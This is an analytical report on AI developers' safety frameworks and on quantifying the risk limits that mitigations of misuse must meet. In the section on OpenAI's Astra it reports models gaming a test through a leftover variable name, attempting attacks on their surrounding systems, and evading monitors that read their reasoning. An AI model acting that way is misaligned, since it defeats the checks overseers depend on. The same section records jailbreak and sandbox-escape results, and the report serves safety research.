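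A model reaches the last threshold, automated research, if it can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI. So far, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, the doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic decided that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

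Past this threshold, the developer should argue that no user, including teams backed by the most capable states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. The developer must also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI systems might be producing much of the evidence, so Anthropic wants the developer to analyse carefully whether those systems have manipulated it.

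Anthropic's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the jailbreak goal in October 2026 with an automated system aimed at its biological weapons classifiers. The company does not guarantee how safe AI this advanced would be. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The article also covers criticism of the company for racing to build self-improving AI, but that criticism doesn't establish which part Anthropic activated.

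The standard rises across the three misuse thresholds because the adversaries get stronger. The developer must deal first with small teams and opportunistic thieves, then with well-funded teams, and eventually with states and its own staff. The permitted increase in risk hardly changes, because each threshold requires that catastrophe not become "significantly more likely".

### From fixed levels to strong arguments

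The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Later versions loosened the lists. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the third level had to withstand. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons came mainly from many people using a shared jailbreak, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. The February 2026 rewrite kept the levels as names for existing protections but dropped them as requirements for future models.

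One reason Anthropic gives is that lists are too rigid, because nobody can yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which controls will then be enough. The other is that if Anthropic alone stopped to add protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the same research centre as Buhl and colleagues, reports a further justification: under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive mitigations or even a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

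Critics object mainly to the loss of the commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that a policy that relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can rewrite at any time, depends on trust. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including filtering very aggressively for biological risks and delaying a model called Mythos.

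Anthropic has since made another such decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the safety standards it must meet before training its next model and delayed the training by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted this. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but it doesn't answer Calvin's point that nothing obliges the company to do so next time.

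The new policy is a weaker promise but a better template for a safety case, because a strong argument, unlike a list of controls, has to reach a conclusion about harm. Deciding who judges an argument's strength is difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good mitigation looks like, and would prefer third parties to judge.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

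OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

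This version, like Anthropic's rewrite, relaxed an earlier promise. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, argued that it set no level of assurance for the safeguards and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. By November 2026, OpenAI had added requirements for a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

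Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the most direct use of safety cases. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, which is the quantity a risk limit would restrict, but the framework doesn't give a figure for it.

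The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code choose their own thresholds and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their own model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, but developers must justify how their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues wanted any safety case built on a framework to include this justification.

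### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. No test score corresponds to "many" or "novel", so deciding whether a model qualifies takes judgement.

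*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. Because of this uncertainty, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

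The designation followed on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that memory may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws during the test.

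Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's privileges and gained full control. These results are strong evidence that Astra could help a serious attacker. They come from a small number of targets, so OpenAI had to extrapolate to "many" critical systems, and it erred on the side of caution.

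For a model at this level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when instructed to do so.

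OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Readers can't check that inference, because the 91.5 percent figure measures one layer of protection against deliberately hostile prompts, and OpenAI's announcement of the decision gave no refusal rate that a Critical model must reach. An outsider couldn't tell from the threshold whether the decision would have been different if Astra had refused 80 percent.

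### The zone of ambiguity

Biological thresholds are harder to apply, because testers can't let a model build a weapon the way they can let it attack a browser. Anthropic uses "zone of ambiguity" to describe cases where tests show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A developer in this zone can no longer make a convincing inability argument, but it also hasn't shown that its model would help anyone kill a thousand people. Anthropic was already in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them.

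OpenAI tested Astra for Critical biology capability using four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them. It scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, where the cut-off was 0.60. On predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, a version of the model trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against a cut-off of 0.75.

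OpenAI calls these cut-offs "indicative" and says they were difficult to set. For three of the four tasks, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are only proxies, since predicting the behaviour of a known protein is very different from designing a weapon. If Astra had scored 0.61 on the protein task, it would have passed the cut-off, but nobody has worked out how much more likely an attack would then be.

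Other results were mixed. Astra scored 48 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, compared with 36 percent for the 80th percentile of human experts. It also got the highest score yet recorded by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on one virology test, but did about as well as Sol or worse on two other biology tests. OpenAI retired an older test after finding that some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a variable left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect.

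When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the sensible response is to act as though it has, as the burden of proof in a safety case implies. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and Anthropic did it with Claude Opus 4. Both companies could do so because they already had the extra protections or could put them in place within weeks. It would be much harder with a model that might have crossed the threshold for novel weapons if weight security at RAND's fourth level took years to build. Caution could then mean a long halt, and the developer would have the strongest motive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

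### What the thresholds leave out

| Threshold | Mitigation | What the developer must argue | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Restrictions that resist jailbreaks; precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | The same to a higher standard; security near RAND's fourth level | Well-resourced teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | None |
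| Anthropic: misaligned systems | A mix of restricted access, code review and monitoring | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security near RAND's fourth level; controls on all staff; closer monitoring of models | States, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophe as a result | None |
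| OpenAI: High | Safeguards before deployment | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | None |
| OpenAI: Critical | Safeguards during development and before deployment | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | None |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | Security and deployment measures that depend on the level | The remaining risk is acceptable | None |
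| EU code: risk tiers | Chosen by the developer | The developer's use of its tiers keeps the risk acceptable | None required |

Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" comes closest to a probability, but a developer could stay within that standard and still exceed Model M's limit. In the earlier illustration, a 1 percent rise in the chance of a biological attack used up the whole limit. A 2 percent rise would be twice the limit, yet few people would call either rise significant.

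The result is more troubling if the phrase applies to each user separately, which is one way to read Anthropic's wording about individuals and small teams. Suppose Model M has ten million customers and raises each one's chance of causing a thousand-death event by one in a trillion per year. The change in any one person would be too small to detect, let alone call significant. Across all customers, the changes add up to one in 100,000 per year, which uses up the entire limit.

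The schemes also track different dangers. Anthropic's table has no threshold for people using a model to carry out cyberattacks, the one area in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research and has no High or Critical threshold for them. Model M's claim covers thousand-death events of every kind, so its developer can't assume that either list is complete.

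Thresholds also divide a gradual increase in danger into steps. A model just below a threshold may need no new protections, although it is barely less dangerous than one just above it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. A safety case has to count the risk from abilities below a threshold too, because the limit applies to the total risk.

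The newest proposals would make thresholds more binding but no more exact. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, as Mathur describes it, regulators could block training, internal use or release when they judged the risk "unacceptable". Altman and Brockman's proposal for OpenAI would define its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This general measure might catch a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, but it is even less directly related to the chance of a thousand deaths than a biology test is, because it isn't tied to any particular way a model could cause harm.

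The frameworks therefore specify what kind of protection Model M needs, but not how well it has to work. They require restrictions that resist jailbreaks and security that stops opportunistic thieves. A monitor could fit that description whether it misses one dangerous request in ten or one in 10,000.

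## Working out how strong the mitigations must be

The number of dangerous requests that Model M's mitigations may let through depends on the risk limit and on how much the model would help an attacker. Finding a number for each is the hard part. The developer can then divide one by the other to work out how strong the mitigations must be.

### A limit and a capability determine the mitigation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a limit on risk, which it calls a "risk tolerance", and turns it into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are proxies for the danger. Most are scores on capability tests, though a developer should also watch for signs outside the company, such as criminals using language models more. Key control indicators are proxies for how well the mitigations work, such as the number of jailbroken conversations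 per month.

The developer sets thresholds for risk indicators and control indicators in pairs. If a model reaches a risk threshold, its mitigations must reach the matching control threshold. Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relation between risk limit, capability and mitigation, in which "setting any two parameters determines the third".

Given a risk limit and a model's capability level, a developer can use the relation to work out the weakest mitigation that would be sufficient. Given the limit and the mitigations it already has, it can work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think this second use is the realistic one for the worst risks, because few mitigations exist for them and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary. If the mitigations can't reach the required level, development has to stop until they can.

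The third use is to start from a capability and a mitigation and work out how much risk the developer is accepting. Doing this for a company's framework would show the risk limit it implies.

Campos and colleagues give one fictional example that pairs a capability level with a required mitigation. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They acknowledge in a footnote that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

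Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators already use risk limits to help decide which safety measures are adequate. They observe that AI companies mostly ask whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, since the harm may depend on people who don't exist or can't get access, or too lax, if many people are likely to try.

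### The arithmetic of one threat path

A test score doesn't give a probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which many published assessments treat as though they were its output. For a single threat path, the simplest risk model that includes mitigations multiplies three numbers:

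$$E = n \times \Delta p \times m$$

Here *E* is the expected number of thousand-death events that the model adds in a year, and *n* is the number of serious attempts a year, meaning sustained efforts by people who intend mass killing. Δ*p* is how much the model's unrestricted help raises an attempt's chance of success, and *m* is the share of attempts that get past the mitigations. When *E* is very small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one event, so the developer can compare it directly with the risk limit.

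*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest published formula. It multiplies the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It counts attackers and attempts separately because AI could increase both the number of attackers and how often each one tries. Model M has no damage term because success already means a thousand-death event. It gives the mitigations their own factor because they are the part the developer controls.

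If *L* is the risk limit, the largest share of attempts that the mitigations may let through is:

$$m = \frac{L}{n \times \Delta p}$$

In the running example, the limit is one in 100,000 a year, as already chosen for Model M, and one person or group makes a serious attempt each year. Both figures are illustrative, as are the added chances of success in the table.

| Added chance of success with unrestricted help | Expected events a year without mitigations | Share of attempts the mitigations must stop |
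|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Model L) | 1 in a million | None |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 99 percent |
| 1 percent (Model M) | 1 in 100 | 99.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 99.99 percent |

Model L needs no mitigation on this path because its unprotected risk is a tenth of the limit, so its developer can rely on an inability argument. With one attempt a year, mitigations become necessary when a model raises the chance of success by more than one in 100,000.

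Model M is now in the third row, which makes it ten times as dangerous without protections as the example used earlier to explain residual risk. Its mitigations must stop 99.9 percent of attempts, letting through only one in 1,000, whereas the row above requires 99 percent and allows one in 100. Each tenfold rise in capability requires the developer to remove nine tenths of the remaining failures.

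Each capability level covers a range of risk, so the required mitigations must be strong enough for the most dangerous model in that range. Suppose models at one level add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the chance of a mass-casualty event, and the framework requires mitigations that cut this risk by 99 percent because that is just enough for a model at the bottom of the range. A model near the top could then meet the requirement and still carry almost ten times the permitted risk.

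### Where the inputs come from

Murray and colleagues estimate the added chance of success by asking experts, mainly about cyberattacks, because it can't be looked up. They first use past incidents to estimate each step of an attack without AI. They then choose a benchmark and rank its tasks by difficulty. For a given task, they ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in developing a certain type of malware if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve relating benchmark score to probability of success.

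The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

To check the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, having altered three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved one person in a field with plenty of incidents to draw on, and spotting a planted error is easier than producing the right number. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts the same conversion for biology, from a measured gain in ability to a change in overall risk. It uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar kinds of events, but experts have much less evidence to draw on in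 biology than in cybersecurity.

The developer must also decide how finely to divide the attack. Small steps are easier to estimate, and a narrow test can inform the estimate for one of them. But Murray and colleagues warn that fine division forces the modeller to choose particular routes and miss others. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate different steps, so the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. An expert who estimates the whole attempt at once imagines a single coherent event.

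### When an input is wrong by a factor of ten

Because the formula only multiplies, a tenfold error in any input produces a tenfold error in the answer. If Model M attracts ten serious attempts a year instead of one, the mitigations must stop 99.99 percent of them. If the added chance of success is also 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the requirement rises to 99.999 percent. If there is instead one attempt a decade and the added chance is 0.1 percent, 90 percent is enough. The permitted share of failures therefore ranges from one in 100,000 to one in ten, a factor of 10,000.

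Errors in estimating how well the mitigations work matter just as much. If the developer believes that 0.1 percent of attempts get through and the true figure is 1 percent, the added risk is one in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit. The formula doesn't give the number of tests needed to tell those two figures apart.

When a developer is unsure of an input, the expected number of events depends on the average of the plausible values, so using the middle value would understate how strong the mitigations must be. Suppose experts think that Model M's added chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The middle value is 1 percent, but the average is 3.7 percent because the high value raises it far more than the low value lowers it. The mitigations would therefore have to stop about 99.97 percent of attempts.

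If the number of attempts is just as uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 a year, its average is also 3.7. Assuming the two uncertainties are unrelated, using both averages instead of the middle values raises the expected harm almost fourteenfold. The mitigations could then let through only about one attempt in 13,700, rather than one in 1,000. Murray and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and multiplies the values. This produces a spread of possible risks instead of one figure.

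The formula also assumes that Model M doesn't change how many people try, although Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether it does. Mitigations may not fully undo such a change. Suppose an attempt without AI help has a 0.1 percent chance of success. Model M's reputation leads one extra person a year to try, the mitigations stop that person from getting any help, and the person carries on using textbooks. The model has added 0.1 percent a year to the probability of a thousand-death event, even though its mitigations worked perfectly. That is a hundred times the limit, so one such person per century would use up the whole limit. Most people whom the model refuses may well give up, but the developer would have to argue for that, and testing the monitor wouldn't provide evidence for it.

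### Dividing the limit

So far, the whole limit has gone to customer misuse. Model M's claim also covers theft of the weights, use inside the company and the model's own actions, so the developer has to divide the one in 100,000 among all four. Campos and colleagues compare a risk limit to a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that cares most about coding might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and accept tighter restrictions on biology.

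If Model M's developer splits the limit equally between misuse by customers and theft, the customer-facing mitigations must stop 99.95 percent of attempts. A thief who runs the weights privately has no monitor to get past, so every attempt with stolen weights carries the full added chance of 1 percent. To keep the risk from theft within its half of the limit, the security team must hold the yearly probability of a theft that leads to a serious attempt below one in 2,000.

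The limit may also have to cover more than one company, since Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If ten developers split a limit of one in 100,000 equally, each gets one in a million. Mitigations for a model at the 1 percent level must then stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

Each of the ten developers needs to stop 99.99 percent of attempts, rather than 99.9 percent, because one attacker can try all ten products. If every product stops 99.9 percent of attempts and the failures are unrelated, that attacker has about a 1 percent chance of getting past at least one. At 99.99 percent each, the chance is about 0.1 percent, which is what the shared limit permits. Developers could stay at 99.9 percent only if attackers divided themselves among the products and each stayed with one, so that each developer faced only a tenth of an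 attempt a year.

An equal division is simple but not necessarily sensible. A developer whose models stay at Model L's level needs only a one-in-a-million allowance. Letting that developer sell the rest of its share might reduce the total cost of protection, but it would also concentrate the risk in the developers with the most dangerous models.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a division inside a safety case. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The safety case's top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is less than one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.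 If the probability were one in 10,000 every quarter, the yearly probability would be about one in 2,500.

The case splits this allowance of one in 10,000 equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't, giving each one in 20,000. It then splits the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's, giving each one in 40,000.

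Barrett and colleagues develop only the scheming branch and leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside their project. Three quarters of the allowance therefore depends on arguments that others would have to write. This is acceptable in an exercise meant to test a method, and they don't claim that the agent is safe to deploy. But a real developer could abuse the same approach by giving a generous allowance to a branch that nobody examines.

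One level further down, the risk limits no longer add up. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through the agent's actions on the company's own systems. The document says nobody has yet divided the scheming limit of one in 40,000 between these two paths, but its claim for the software path uses all of it. The other path has no figure, only a promise of "acceptable residual risk". If the software path used its full share, any risk from the other path would push the total over the limit.

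The sums work only if every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. RobotCorp's rule assigns a scenario with several causes to the branch for the dominant one, but Barrett and colleagues note that they haven't tested the rule on mixed cases. One mixed case would be an employee with a grudge who finds the agent unexpectedly willing to help. Whoever writes the malice case might assume that the scheming case covers this employee, and vice versa.

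A more basic problem is that the case doesn't explain where its one in 10,000 target came from. Its list of defeaters includes "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment". Every allocation below the target is half of the figure above it, which suggests that the allocations were based more on convenience than on evidence about which harms are likely or cheap to prevent. Model M's limit does have a derivation, though a contestable one.

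### When two mitigations fail together

Few single mitigations stop 99.9 percent of determined attempts, so a developer will usually combine several. Suppose Model M has two, each of which misses 3 percent of serious attempts (again illustrative). An attempt succeeds in getting help only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, so that failing to stop an attempt with one mitigation says nothing about the other, the share that gets through is:

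$$0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009 = 0.09\%$$

This is just under the 0.1 percent that Model M is allowed to let through. The developer seems to have combined two mediocre barriers into a strong one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each mitigation's misses have a cause that defeats both, for example a kind of disguised request that neither was trained to recognise. Such attempts make up 0.3 percent of the total and all of them get through. The remaining misses, 2.7 percent for each mitigation, are still independent:

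$$0.003 + 0.027 \times 0.027 \approx 0.0037 = 0.37\%$$

The added risk is now about one in 27,000 a year, nearly four times the limit. Testing each mitigation alone would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 3 percent. To keep the rate at which both miss within 0.1 percent, the two could share no more than about one in 280 of their misses.

Shared misses limit how much a developer gains by improving each mitigation. If the developer cuts both miss rates from 3 percent to 1 percent and a tenth of the misses are still shared, about 0.11 percent of attempts get through, which is still slightly too many. If both miss rates stay at 3 percent, adding a third mitigation that also misses 3 percent and is defeated by the same disguise only lowers the share that gets through from 0.37 to about 0.30 percent. A third mitigation with the same miss rate but unrelated misses would lower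 it to about 0.01 percent. For a developer with money for one more mitigation, how differently it works from the first two therefore matters more than its miss rate.

The practical remedy is to test mitigations together, by running the attempts that the first mitigation missed against the second and counting how many it stops. The second would stop 97 percent of those attempts if the misses were independent, but only about 88 percent if a tenth of the misses were shared.

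Touzet and colleagues criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk because they tend to overlook dependencies of this kind. RobotCorp, however, acknowledges in its safety case that its protections are jointly sufficient only if no two share a way of failing, and lists the possibility that some do as an open defeater of high severity.

This problem may be one reason other industries don't rely on multiplied probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm, "deterministic" guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. The researchers want the same for AI but think current models can't easily provide it, because the models result from an optimisation process that nobody fully understands. Until that changes, a developer has to argue about miss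 rates and what the misses have in common.

A single cause can let many attempts succeed, just as it can make several mitigations fail. One published jailbreak might help everyone who tries that week, so "99.9 percent of attempts" is an average over periods when the mitigations work well and periods when they don't. If Model M's mitigations failed completely for nine hours and worked perfectly for the rest of the year, about 0.1 percent of the year would be unprotected, which is the entire allowance under the simple formula.

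### A fuller model that counts time

That last result is too harsh if an attempt takes months, because nine hours of unrestricted help would cover only a small part of it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build their model around how long an attempt takes. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an effort as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by making an attempt take longer than most people are willing to spend.

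Their model calculates the risk under different conditions with an equation of this form:

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who has spent time *t* succeeds, and *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) describes how much time people are prepared to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over those people. If *D* counts each success as one event with a thousand deaths, the result is the expected number of such events a year, as in the simple formula.

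The developer works out *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference between the two is the marginal risk. (The published equation for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one. This looks like a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for that purpose.)

A second equation brings in the safeguards:

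$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days to the time it takes to get those requests answered, so the person reaches the same chance of success later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs 200 answers and asks for ten a day, which takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 100 days. If 60 percent of the people who begin would persist for 20 days but only 3 percent would persist for 120, the safeguards stop 95 percent of those who would otherwise have got all 200 answers, well short of Model M's 99.9 percent. To reach that figure, the developer would have to make the delay so long that only six in 10,000 of those who begin would persist to the end.

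The required strength of the mitigations then depends on how many would-be mass murderers are exceptionally patient. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate the distribution of patience among them. The delay from the safeguards is easier to measure, because the developer can hire a red team to attack them and record how long the team needs to get each answer.

Measuring safeguards in days also offers a way to combine them. When a red-team member's suspicious requests would have led to a ban, Clymer and colleagues tell them so but leave the account open, since replacing it would slow the test down. They then add the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team estimates. This captures part of the dependence between the safeguards, because a red-team member who fools the classifiers both finishes sooner and triggers fewer bans, and each of these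 lowers the recorded time.

The safety case built on this model has three main sub-claims. The first is that the assistant could raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one threat path. The second is that the risk on that path stays below the limit while the safeguards and the developer's response policies are in force. The third is that they will remain in force. The case supports the third with a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Model M's claim includes theft of the weights, so its safety case would have to expand that judgement into a separate branch with its own evidence and share of the risk limit.

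The response policies matter because safeguards can fail suddenly. The developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, and if it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to fix them or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks every kind of request, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because the people helped by the jailbreak still have most of their work ahead of them. A month would be far too slow for a threat path that took only a few days, and they leave that problem open.

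The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak might persuade people to begin an attempt. The main model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent of one another, and that AI affects the risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

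They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally better than no model, but worry that very cautious settings would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Even in the simple formula, cautious estimates multiply. If Model M's developer triples its best estimates of the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the share that gets through, the calculated risk is 27 times its best estimate. To meet a limit of one in 100,000, the best estimate of the risk would have to be about one in 2.7 million.

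## What evidence can and cannot show about very rare events

Model M's developer has calculated that its mitigations must stop 99.9 percent of serious attempts. The developer got that figure by assuming values for two terms in the threat-path formula, the number of serious attempts a year (*n*) and the added chance of success with the model's unrestricted help (Δ*p*). It now needs evidence for both values, and evidence that the share of attempts getting past the mitigations (*m*) is no higher than one in 1,000.

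### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose hired attackers make *N* separate attempts to get dangerous help from Model M, and every attempt fails. If the true share that gets through is *m*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *m*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how large *m* could be before a clean run became less than 5 percent likely:

$$(1-m)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

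If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The 3,000 is 1,000 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 20, which is roughly 3. If one attempt succeeds, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts in total to support the same claim.

| Share of attempts stopped | Trials needed if none gets through | Trials needed if one gets through | Person-years for a clean run at two weeks per trial |
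|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 300 | 470 | 12 |
| 99.9 percent | 3,000 | 4,700 | 115 |
| 99.99 percent | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,150 |

The last column uses two weeks because Clymer and colleagues counted only efforts longer than that as attempts. A developer could send 3,000 separate prompts in an afternoon, but a refused prompt isn't a failed attempt, because a real attacker will send another.

The mitigations also need to be better than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If they let through an average of one attempt in 1,000, they would block all 3,000 trial attempts only 5 percent of the time. At one in 10,000, they would do so about 74 percent of the time.

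No one can test the top-level claim directly. To show that Model M adds less than one in 100,000 a year to the probability of a thousand-death event, someone would have to observe about 300,000 years without one. An engine maker can shorten a test by running a thousand engines at once, but the developer has only one world to observe and so has to work through the formula instead.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

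Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

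They then checked whether the trend from debugging could supply the missing evidence. In one program, removing bugs had cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program to the aircraft target, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

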